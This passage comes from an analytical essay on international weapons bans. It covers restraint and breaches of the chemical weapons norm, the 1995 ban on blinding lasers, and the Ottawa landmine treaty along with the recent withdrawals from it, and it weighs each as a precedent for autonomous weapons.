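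In March 2026 the head of the OPCW applied the criterion to epibatidine, a poison found in a South American frog. Five European governments had concluded that someone used it to kill the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the ban covers any use of a toxic chemical to harm people, whether the chemical comes from a frog or a laboratory. The ban also doesn't depend on how much pain the chemical causes, so a painless gas would still be illegal. A technological fix of the kind that Rosert and Sauer feared for autonomous weapons therefore couldn't weaken the ban.

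### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Germany and its European enemies had all used gas in the First World War, and all had it in the Second, but none made it a weapon of battle. They cannot have held back out of general humanity, because they bombed each other's cities, and Germany's leaders were murdering Jews in gas chambers at the same time.

According to Price and Tannenwald, historians usually give three explanations: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it.

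Fear of retaliation mattered. Germany had developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but in 1943 an industrial chemist wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Winston Churchill was ready to spray mustard gas on the beaches if the Germans landed in 1940. In 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, he asked his staff to study gas attacks on German cities and dismissed the moral objection as "simply a question of fashion". The chiefs of staff advised against it because they expected Germany to reply in kind and doubted that gas would be decisive.

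Churchill's memo counts against the view that stigma restrained everyone. But Price and Tannenwald raise a good question for those who think fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas. Both sides also expected retaliation for bombing cities and sinking merchant ships, and did both anyway, so it is unclear why they would have feared gas more.

In 1939 there were international rules or understandings against unrestricted submarine warfare, the bombing of civilians and gas. Only the restraint on gas lasted, although the submarine rule was at least as clear. Jeffrey Legro, an American political scientist, attributed the difference to military culture, meaning what each service thought war was about and what it trained and bought weapons for. The German navy had built its plans around submarines and the Royal Air Force around bombing, but no service had built its plans around gas. Officers saw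 it as a nuisance that would slow their troops down, so they neglected it and didn't press politicians for permission to use it.

Price and Tannenwald accept that armies were unprepared to use gas in the Second World War, but they think this was because legal and moral opposition between the wars had stopped officers from treating it as an ordinary weapon. This is plausible, though officers also had professional reasons to dislike gas. Unreadiness also explains less about the later years of the war, because by 1944 Britain had large stocks and detailed plans.

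The best case for Price and Tannenwald's argument is the Pacific war. Japanese soldiers were defending islands from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been extremely effective, and Price and Tannenwald say the Americans faced no threat of retaliation. That goes too far, since Japan had gas and was using it in China, and gas in the Pacific might have started a gas war in Europe. But by the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan could do little to American cities. President Roosevelt had declared in 1943 that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" outlawed such weapons and that America would never use them first. American planners discussed using gas in the invasion of Japan, but American forces never used it, though they burned Tokyo and destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

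Fear of retaliation probably did the most to prevent gas warfare between Britain and Germany in the Second World War, but it worked partly because the line between using gas and not using it was clear. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "some gas" raises the question of how much and where, while "no gas" is simple. Bombing had escalated in small steps, from airfields to factories to whole districts, and each side could blame the other for the latest step, but the Hague and Geneva agreements had left no such steps for gas.

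### Who broke the ban, and what they said

Most large breaches have been against unprotected people. Italy joined the Protocol in 1928, then attacked Ethiopia, another party, with mustard gas from the air in 1935 and 1936. The Ethiopians had few masks, and many went barefoot. Italy avoided publicly admitting the attacks. At the League of Nations, it argued that the Protocol did not forbid reprisals and cited the killing of captured Italian airmen. The League's sanctions excluded oil and ended in July 1936. In 1996, an Italian defence minister finally admitted that Italy had used gas.

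Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it when it invaded China in 1937. Its army used tear gas, vomiting agents and mustard gas there until 1945. It denied doing so and ordered troops to remove the evidence, but left large numbers of gas shells behind. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them and may miss the next, in 2027.

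Iraq's attacks on Iran in the 1980s were the worst test of the ban since 1918. Iraq, a party to the Protocol since 1931, used mustard gas and then nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 its air force gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja. Scientists for Global Responsibility gives very rough estimates of 20,000 Iranian and 5,000 Kurdish deaths.

Iraq at first denied using gas, though a military spokesman boasted in 1984 that there was an insecticide for every harmful insect. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used gas, saying that Iran had used it first and that Iraq had a right to defend itself against invasion. UN investigators had found repeated Iraqi use. The Security Council condemned the attacks but imposed no sanctions, partly because the great powers did not want Iran to win.

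The norm came closest to collapse when Iraq gained militarily from gas, admitted using it and faced almost no penalty. Governments responded with new law. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the Protocol, and four years later the convention opened for signature. Even Aziz had defended Iraq with an excuse that the reservations to the Protocol had made respectable, rather than claiming that gas was a weapon like any other.

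Syria was not a member of the convention when its forces killed several hundred people or more with sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. According to *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013), the attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention and handed over the stockpile it declared. Price (2013) argued in a blog post at the time that the attack was strengthening the taboo against gas, because both sides denied responsibility and so confirmed that no respectable government could use it.

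Syria's government continued to carry out chemical attacks and deny them. President Bashar al-Assad called the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 a complete fabrication. In January 2026 OPCW investigators, in the seventh incident they had examined, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Price was right about what governments would say, but the stigma didn't protect Syrians from a regime that was fighting for survival and had a powerful ally.

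Syria's new government has worked with the OPCW since Assad fell in December 2024. By March 2026 they had resolved only 7 of 26 gaps in Syria's old declarations, and more than 100 sites may need a visit. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that OPCW members restored those rights in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls it the first such work there since 2014.

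In Ukraine the chemical at issue is mostly CS, the tear gas that police forces use. Laboratories working for the OPCW found it in a grenade and soil from a trench (OPCW, 2024), and later in every grenade they tested from a set of Ukrainian dugouts (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW does not identify who used it in these reports, because it has a mandate to name users only in Syria.

In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, carried out with OPCW help, became the first to tie the use of tear gas in the war to Russian troops. Its main evidence, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), is a September 2024 video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a grenade falling on Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine counts about 14,000 such incidents in the war, up from about 4,600 by October 2024, according to Chemistry World. It says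 3,000 of them left soldiers needing medical care. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

Russia denies all of it. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the Ukrainian report, but Russia's envoy said it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel. He has also argued, in TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025), that naming the guilty goes beyond the convention. Aleshin (2026) reports in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* that Russia in turn accuses Ukraine of firing chloropicrin in January and April 2026.

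Officers at the front have been less careful. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* notes that a Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers. If Ukraine's figures are even roughly right, Russian troops now use tear gas routinely, and the norm no longer restrains them. Violating it still has diplomatic consequences for Russia. In the elections to the OPCW's Executive Council for 2026 to 2028, Russia failed to win a seat for the third time running, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*.

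Sudan has also been accused of using chemical weapons, and the United States imposed sanctions over the allegations in 2025. allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that the government responded by affirming its commitment to the convention and saying that a national committee was checking the claims.

No accused government, from Italy to Sudan, has defended gas with Haldane's argument that it is no worse than other weapons. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, the norm against gas is therefore not eroding in general, though one side in Ukraine seems to be breaching it on such a scale that each new report is less remarkable.

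### Honour, civilisation or harm?

The oldest part of the norm, the rule against poison, rested mainly on honour. The objection to gas drew on that rule but was also based on harm from the start, since the delegates of 1899 feared for women and children in towns under attack. Halabja showed that they were right. For people without masks, gas can be far worse than shelling, and it reaches those sheltering in cellars. Haldane's figures were sound for trained soldiers, but they did not cover the people whom later governments gassed.

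Harm doesn't explain why the ban is so complete, though. If governments had been comparing suffering, they would have outlawed gas against civilians and allowed at least tear gas against armies, or else outlawed some high explosives too. They have treated every use of gas as unacceptable, and Price's account of civilised standing explains this better than casualty figures do. It also explains some of the breaches. Italy and Japan used gas on people whom Europeans of the time did not count as fully civilised, much as the medieval Church left archers free to shoot non-Christians. An alternative explanation is that those victims had no masks and could not retaliate, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the breaches alone.

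Hardly anyone in this history argued that gas violates the victim's dignity in the sense now used against autonomous weapons. Opponents saw its use as a disgrace to the user. By 1993 even the language of civilisation had faded, and in the preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention states said they were acting "for the sake of all mankind".

The ban on tear gas in war shows how far the rule against gas has moved from comparing wounds, though the ban can still be defended on grounds of harm. CS, a tear gas, is among the least lethal weapons that soldiers drop on one another in Ukraine. But a soldier who gets a CS grenade in his dugout must either stay in the gas or climb out into the open, where drones and shells, both legal weapons, can kill him.

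## Why were blinding lasers banned before they were used?

Campaigners against blinding lasers reminded people of the gas attacks of the First World War. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in that war. Thirteen months later, at a CCW conference in Vienna, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet fielded such weapons in any numbers.

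These lasers are dangerous because the eye's lens focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, making it about 100,000 times more intense. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the beam burns the retina, and a very short pulse can also burst blood vessels, so that blood blocks the victim's sight. Doctors cannot reverse the damage. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they gather more light. McCall (1997), in *Blinded by the Light*, explains that victims usually lose the centre of their vision, so they keep some sight but can hardly read, drive or aim a rifle.

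Since the 1970s tanks have carried laser rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target. Many of these can blind anyone looking towards them, and armies learned partly by accident that lasers could do this. McCall suggests that such accidents may have given weapon designers the idea of using lasers to blind people deliberately.

### From science fiction to a treaty

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it would cause unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who later took part in the negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, while most thought the weapons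 were science fiction.

The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists and eye doctors worked out what the weapons would do, and surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule.

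Governments were harder to convince. Many officials readily accepted that armies should protect civilians but struggled with the idea that the law limits what soldiers may do to each other in battle. Lasers are also precise and would not kill, so the most familiar objections to weapons did not apply. The CCW conference was meant to deal with landmines, and it considered a new protocol on lasers only because Sweden kept pressing for one. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of the protocol. Only the United States opposed it, but the consensus rule allowed a single country to block it.

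Two pieces of news helped the campaign that spring and summer. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the laser's main uses. The US Army was also preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks the news helped because officials could no longer treat blinding lasers as a distant prospect or assume that only a few armies would have them.

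American military lawyers had concluded that blinding enemy soldiers was legal. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support a treaty. The army had signed a contract for fifty LCMS prototypes the day before, and Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's officials had worded the policy to protect existing programmes. But the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS in October, and on 13 October the conference adopted the ban as Protocol IV to the CCW.

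### Suffering, fear and cost

The campaigners made the legal argument that blinding causes unnecessary suffering, so they had to show that the wound was unusually bad and the weapon not very useful. They pointed out that about 60 per cent of battle casualties recover fully, whereas a soldier with a destroyed retina never does. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the American programmes and concluded that guided weapons already did most of what lasers could. A laser gunner also could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone.

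Campaigners also appealed to the fear of blindness. A laser is silent, and soldiers might not know that the enemy had one until it blinded them. Speakers in Vienna called the weapon inhumane and abhorrent, and the European Parliament condemned it in the words of the Martens Clause. When the conference adopted the ban, an ICRC director called it a victory of "civilization over barbarity", much as diplomats had once spoken of gas.

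The argument from cost was about caring for blinded soldiers after a war. McCall cites ICRC estimates that lasers might cause between a quarter and a half of all casualties. The worst eye injuries need specialist surgery within 48 hours, and American veterans' hospitals could take only about 1,000 blind patients at a time and had 1,500 more waiting. Poorer countries would have coped far worse. The casualty estimates were guesses about a weapon that nobody had used on that scale, but they gave governments a selfish reason to support the ban. The ICRC also warned that the lasers would cost no more than a rifle, so a rich army would soon face them too.

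### "Better blind than dead"

Governments that opposed the ban argued that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. The ICRC took this argument seriously enough to devote one of its expert meetings to comparing blindness with other injuries.

Human Rights Watch replied that armies wanted lasers to make killing easier, not to replace it. They expected to blind enemy soldiers and then shoot them while they could not see to take cover or fire back. McCall gives another reply, from the ICRC's experts, that the law does not always treat death as the worst thing that can happen to someone, since states that allow the death penalty still forbid torture.

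Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* criticizes the ICRC's description of blind people as "virtually unable to work or to function independently". It argues that this insults disabled people, millions of whom live productive and happy lives, and implies that death is preferable to blindness. It also points out that the law lets a navy burn enemy sailors to death with a laser but forbids using a laser built to blind them.

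The criticism of the ICRC's language is fair. Almost anyone would rather lose their sight than their life, and campaigners did not need to deny it. Their better argument was that giving armies lasers in addition to rifles and artillery would blind more soldiers without reducing deaths. This prediction is weakest for guards and peacekeepers, who might use a laser instead of a rifle, but the ban still allows them to use lasers that dazzle temporarily.

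### What Protocol IV forbids and permits

Protocol IV prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ICRC insisted on stating this explicitly because the French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively". States may not transfer the weapons to anyone, but they may still make and keep them. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate.

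The ban covers only blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Another article permits blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. A laser aimed at an electronic camera, for example, damages the camera and might happen to blind somebody nearby. But Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call it a side effect when a soldier aims a laser at binoculars, because the beam passes through the glass without harming it and blinds the person holding them. Even so, a weapon designed only to blind people looking through gunsights seems to fall outside the definition of a prohibited weapon, and Human Rights Watch had objected to the phrase "unenhanced vision" for that reason.

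States must also take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding people permanently with other lasers. Britain and the United States had feared that a stricter rule would expose soldiers using rangefinders to war crimes charges. The German delegation answered that the conference should worry about potential victims instead. The compromise places the duty on governments, which must train their troops.

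Dazzlers, which overwhelm the eye for seconds or minutes, are legal unless they are designed to blind permanently. They differ little physically from blinding lasers, because a laser strong enough to dazzle at long range will blind at close range. One expert told McCall that in daylight a laser can hardly dazzle anyone without doing lasting damage.

Protocol IV defines permanent blindness as "irreversible and uncorrectable" loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. Delegates equated this with eyesight below 20/200, which means seeing at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 200. An eye specialist told them that this scale suits cataracts, which blur vision, but not lasers, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations wanted a number anyway, and one said that its weapons designers needed one.

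Under this definition, medical advances could weaken the ban, which is not true of the ban on gas. If surgeons learn to repair a burned retina, the same laser will no longer cause permanent blindness in the legal sense, and an army could argue that using it is legal. Just Security already cites advances in treating blindness as a reason to doubt the ban.

### Was the objection about harm or dignity?

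The campaign against blinding lasers rested mainly on the harm they would cause. Judged by deaths alone, they would have been among the least objectionable weapons on the battlefield, but blindness is an injury that doctors can describe and compare with others, and the ICRC spent three years doing so.

The comparison with torture suggests an objection closer to dignity, because we condemn torture for how it treats a person as well as for the pain. Protocol IV also bases its ban on the designer's purpose. Using a laser weapon designed to blind is a breach, but a soldier may lose his sight to a rangefinder without anyone breaking the law. If the ban were only about the injury, the purpose should make no difference.

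Harm can explain this too. Rangefinders and laser guidance make other weapons more accurate, which Poland thought had a self-evident humanitarian benefit. Banning every laser that might blind someone could therefore have killed more civilians. Revulsion at deliberate blinding strengthened the case for a ban, but few people in the negotiations seem to have argued that blinding would be wrong even if it did little damage. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law clinic, similarly associates blinding lasers with inhumane physical injury and autonomous weapons with violations of dignity.

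### How well has the ban lasted?

The ban came into force on 30 July 1998. The ICRC's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) called it the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before anyone deployed it on the battlefield. However, armies had probably already used lasers against people's eyes. A CIA document of June 1997 put Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers in the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 at more than 4,000, and described the number as a sign that Iraq had used some lasers to injure. Many of these lasers were probably tank rangefinders. Britain fitted dazzlers to warships around the time of the Falklands War in 1982. McCall cites a press report linking them to the loss of three Argentine aircraft, although a defence ministry spokesman said there was no evidence that the navy had used them. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American soldier looking through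 a rangefinder saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in his left eye.

The ban came before armies had bought purpose-built blinding weapons in large numbers, and they have not done so since. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser from the market by 1996. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the American law professor Crootof called the ban by far the most successful on a new type of weapon. Crootof wrote that no party had broken it and that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in war, though the Iraqi evidence casts doubt on the second claim.

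Most near-breaches of the ban have involved dazzlers. American and British troops used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* reports that in 2009 a laser from his own side blinded an American soldier in one eye. Drollette (2014) writes that researchers funded by the US Air Force admitted in 2000 that others could easily adapt their work on protecting soldiers' eyes to blind the enemy.

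More recent incidents have happened in peacetime. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser, and China replied that its crew had used harmless devices to measure distance and speed. The ban doesn't cover temporary effects, so these incidents do not show that China broke it, but they do suggest that a navy can use lasers against people's eyes without admitting to having a blinding weapon.

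No army seems to have wanted a permanently blinding laser badly enough to test the ban. By 1995 the United States had reportedly spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. Perry found little support for them among senior officers, and an under-secretary said there were "no ascertainable military requirements". The US Army had planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS rifles, but the LCMS weighed 42 pounds, and the Norinco laser weighed more than 70. Armies could also do much of the same work lawfully with dazzlers, or with lasers that burn out cameras. They have obeyed the ban since 1995, but have given up little by doing so.

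### Are lasers a good precedent for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have often cited Protocol IV. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that states had faced the same worries about blinding lasers. They feared that a cheap weapon would spread to terrorists and abusive governments, disagreed about whether existing law covered it, and wanted to protect useful technology. Yet they agreed on a ban, while militaries kept using lasers to guide bombs and lasers became routine in eye surgery. The ICRC's experts had also predicted in 1991 that rich countries would keep their advantage in blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. In Human Rights Watch's view, this prediction helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

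Crootof replied that the ban on lasers worked because of features that autonomous weapons lack. Crootof combined two historical studies into a list of twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. They include a weapon that is ineffective, other ways of achieving the same military aim, effects that people already understand, a clear and narrow rule, and breaches that others can identify. Governments knew in 1995 what they were giving up, and dazzlers could often serve the same purpose. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and go where people would not survive, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a machine or a person chose the target. Only one of the twelve features, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

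Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons could transform warfare in a way that blinding lasers would not have, but concluded that this difference made a ban more urgent. As Crootof pointed out, it did not consider how the difference would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. A weapon's danger is a good reason to want a ban, but the military usefulness that makes it dangerous also makes governments less likely to agree to one. In 1995 the only open opponent of the laser ban dropped its opposition within eight months, while Russia and the United States are still blocking rules on autonomous weapons after thirteen years.

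Banning a weapon early doesn't ensure that the ban will last, as the failure of the 1899 declaration on gas shells showed. The laser ban is more useful as evidence that governments can outlaw one use of a technology while keeping the rest. Campaigners against autonomous weapons need to show this because computers that recognise objects have many peaceful uses.

The case of blinding lasers also shows a problem with banning only anti-personnel autonomous weapons. A laser aimed at binoculars blinds whoever is holding them, and an army can claim that the binoculars were the target. Similarly, a drone designed to recognise rifles would kill whoever was carrying one, and the army could say that the drone attacks only objects.

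## Why did the landmine ban succeed, and why are states leaving it?

Governments outlawed blinding lasers before armies had bought many of them. Anti-personnel landmines, small charges that explode when someone steps on them or catches a tripwire, were already in almost every arsenal. Armies had used them for more than a century, and the cheapest cost about three dollars. In 1997 most of the world's governments agreed to give them up anyway. No state left the treaty for 28 years, but five European states withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026.

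### How campaigners used the victims

A mine can still explode after the war ends, so many of its victims are farmers, herders and children. *The Coward's War* (1991), a report by the human rights groups Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb to a mine. The title objects to mines on grounds of honour by calling those who lay them cowards, but the report's argument is about amputations.

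ICRC surgeons supplied much of the medical evidence for the ban. Doctors could describe and count the injuries and estimate their cost. A buried mine drives soil, grass and bits of shoe up into the leg, so surgeons often have to amputate well above the wound and operate several times. A child who survives outgrows an artificial leg in months.

In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), with the American activist Jody Williams as coordinator. Campaigners said that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year and that about 110 million mines lay in the ground. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the Norwegian Nobel Committee repeated a figure of more than 100 million when it gave the campaign and Williams the Peace Prize in October 1997.

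That second number was little better than a guess, and mine-clearance specialists later thought it far too high. The weak estimate doesn't seem to have hurt the campaign. A single mine can make a field unusable, and visiting ministers and journalists could see the amputees for themselves. Diana, Princess of Wales, met some of them in Angola in January 1997, on the trip that produced the famous photographs of her walking through a minefield in body armour. An objection based on harm can evidently remain persuasive despite a bad statistic if the harm is easy to see.

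In her Nobel lecture, Williams said that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a grandmother collecting firewood, and that it does not recognise peace when peace comes. Her first complaint was about distinction. Her second, that mines remain dangerous after a war ends, was more unusual, because a shell that hits the wrong person does so on the day someone fires it.

### Were the mines worth having?

The ICRC asked Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, to study how useful mines had been, because governments could accept the humanitarian case against mines and still argue that their soldiers needed them. His study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome.

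Mines delay an attacker only if soldiers watch the minefield and fire on anyone who tries to cross it. Laying, marking and mapping a minefield properly takes time, and armies under pressure skipped the mapping, then lost their own men to the mines. Blagden concluded that the harm to civilians far outweighed the mines' limited military value, and more than fifty officers from 19 countries endorsed the findings. In April 1996 a group of retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that the mines were not essential.

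The study found that landmines did great harm and had little military value, which made the ban easy to justify. But that justification depended on a judgement about military value, which another war could change.

### Attaching mines to older rules

Richard Price, who also traced the stigma against gas, argued in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that campaigners changed what governments thought their interests were, partly by "grafting", or attaching a new norm to norms that people already accept. Campaigners presented mines as a breach of the rule of distinction and of the rule against unnecessary suffering, and compared them with poison gas, which governments already considered unacceptable.

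Price also describes how the burden of proof shifted from campaigners to defence ministries once the casualty reports were public. The ministries had to explain publicly why they needed landmines, and several found that they had never examined the question.

Grafting can't be the whole explanation. The same rules would seem to condemn an anti-vehicle mine that blows up a bus, yet governments have refused to give up anti-vehicle mines. Armies thought these were much more useful than anti-personnel mines, so the older rules seem to have had the most force where following them meant losing little military advantage.

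### From Geneva to Ottawa

The first attempt to restrict mines went through the CCW, whose members agreed in May 1996 only to tighten the existing rules. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. Global Rift recounts that he ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty.

Governments negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed voting, so no country had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that protect South Korea, and refused to sign when it didn't get them. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect on 1 March 1999.

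Under the Ottawa Convention, members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years, apart from a few kept for training, and clear their mined land within ten, though they may ask for more time to clear it. States attached reservations to the 1925 gas treaty, but the convention forbids them. The preamble justifies the ban by the harm mines do, saying that they kill or maim "hundreds of people every week", especially children. It also cites the rules of distinction and unnecessary suffering, much as Price's account would predict.

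### The technological fix that campaigners refused

The 1996 rules in Geneva included the kind of technological fix that Rosert and Sauer fear for autonomous weapons. Armies could still scatter anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas if the mines destroyed themselves within 30 days, a limit that addressed Williams's complaint about time. No more than one in ten mines could fail to self-destruct, and a backup had to disable nearly all of those within 120 days.

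Campaigners rejected self-destructing mines because, during the 30 days before they destroy themselves, they are no better than other mines at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. They also doubted that poorer armies would give up cheap mines while rich ones kept expensive ones. They distrusted the makers' claims too, and later evidence supported them. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the American government, reported that clearance teams in one sector of Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 American mines left from the Gulf War that should have destroyed themselves. The Pentagon's own estimate of the failure rate implied about a dozen such failures in the whole war.

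A better design doesn't automatically overcome a harm-based objection to a weapon. The campaign rejected the proposed fix because it was partial and its proponents couldn't show that it worked. An effective fix would have been much harder to reject.

### A machine that kills without a decision

A landmine is a crude machine that kills people without a human deciding to at that moment. Its sensor is a pressure plate or a wire, and its target profile is a weight or a tug. It fits the functional definition of an autonomous weapon quite well if stepping on a plate counts as "selection". Some mines still in the ground date from the two World Wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), so the person who armed a mine may have died decades before its victim was born.

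The treaty defines a mine by how it is set off, covering any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The American Claymore, which sprays about 700 steel balls, is therefore legal if a soldier watches the path and presses the trigger, but banned if it is set off by a tripwire. The wound is the same in both cases.

The negotiators of the landmine ban cared about what triggers a mine because a soldier watching a path can see that the figure on it is a child. Their aim was to prevent harm, not to defend the principle that only humans should decide to kill. The ban is still a precedent for requiring a human decision, adopted sixteen years before states began to discuss autonomous weapons.

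The definition also shows how hard it is to separate weapons against people from weapons against objects. It excludes mines designed to go off under a vehicle, even when they carry a device that kills anyone who tries to move them. Some of these mines have fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. The ICBL says the treaty covers those, but some member states disagree.

### What the ban has achieved

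The treaty's best result is that 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Global Rift, which draws on *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the ICBL's yearly report. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia. The number of states with land contaminated by these mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) records 163 square kilometres cleared in 2025 and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed.

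The ban also influenced states that never joined. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, when the campaign was just beginning, and has used hardly any since the Gulf War. For years only a handful of governments, such as those of Myanmar and North Korea, laid new ones. Some members accused of violating the ban have denied it, as governments accused of using gas have. When Thai soldiers lost limbs on the Cambodian border in July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines. Cambodia denied it and blamed old ones.

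The annual casualty total fell to about 3,500 in 2013, the lowest the Monitor has recorded. By 2024 it was 6,279, and nine in ten of the casualties were civilians, according to UN News (2025). MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 6,929 or more, the highest since 2020, with civilians making up 84 per cent. At least 1,955 of the people counted in 2025 died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

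These totals are minimums, because many victims in remote places are never recorded. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) draws on several sources, including UNICEF and ACLED (a project that records political violence), and researchers revise the numbers as more reports arrive. The totals also include people hurt by unexploded shells, cluster bomblets and home-made mines, so they cover much more than the factory-made mines most people associate with the treaty.

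It would be a mistake to credit the treaty with the difference between the 26,000 casualties a year of the 1990s and today's 7,000, because the earlier figure was an extrapolation and the later one is a count of recorded cases. It would also be wrong to blame the treaty for the recent rise, since half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined. Myanmar had 1,891 and Syria 1,602, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

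### Who has left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban, and Finland's government announced the same intention two weeks later. A member can withdraw by giving the UN six months' notice. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026. Lebanon joined in the meantime, so the five departures reduced membership from 166 to 162.

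Five of the 166 members have left, which is significant because most members have no reason to want mines. Of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway has stayed in. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. Staying was probably easier for Norway because its border with Russia is short and far to the north, while Finland's runs for more than 1,300 kilometres.

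Finland joined the ban only in 2012 and then destroyed more than a million mines. It now wants a million new ones, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Finland seeking one million land mines as it eyes Russian threat* (2026). Белкин's report for Russian state television, *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин на 100 млн евро* (2026), puts the cost at about 100 million euros over several years, with production due to begin in 2028.

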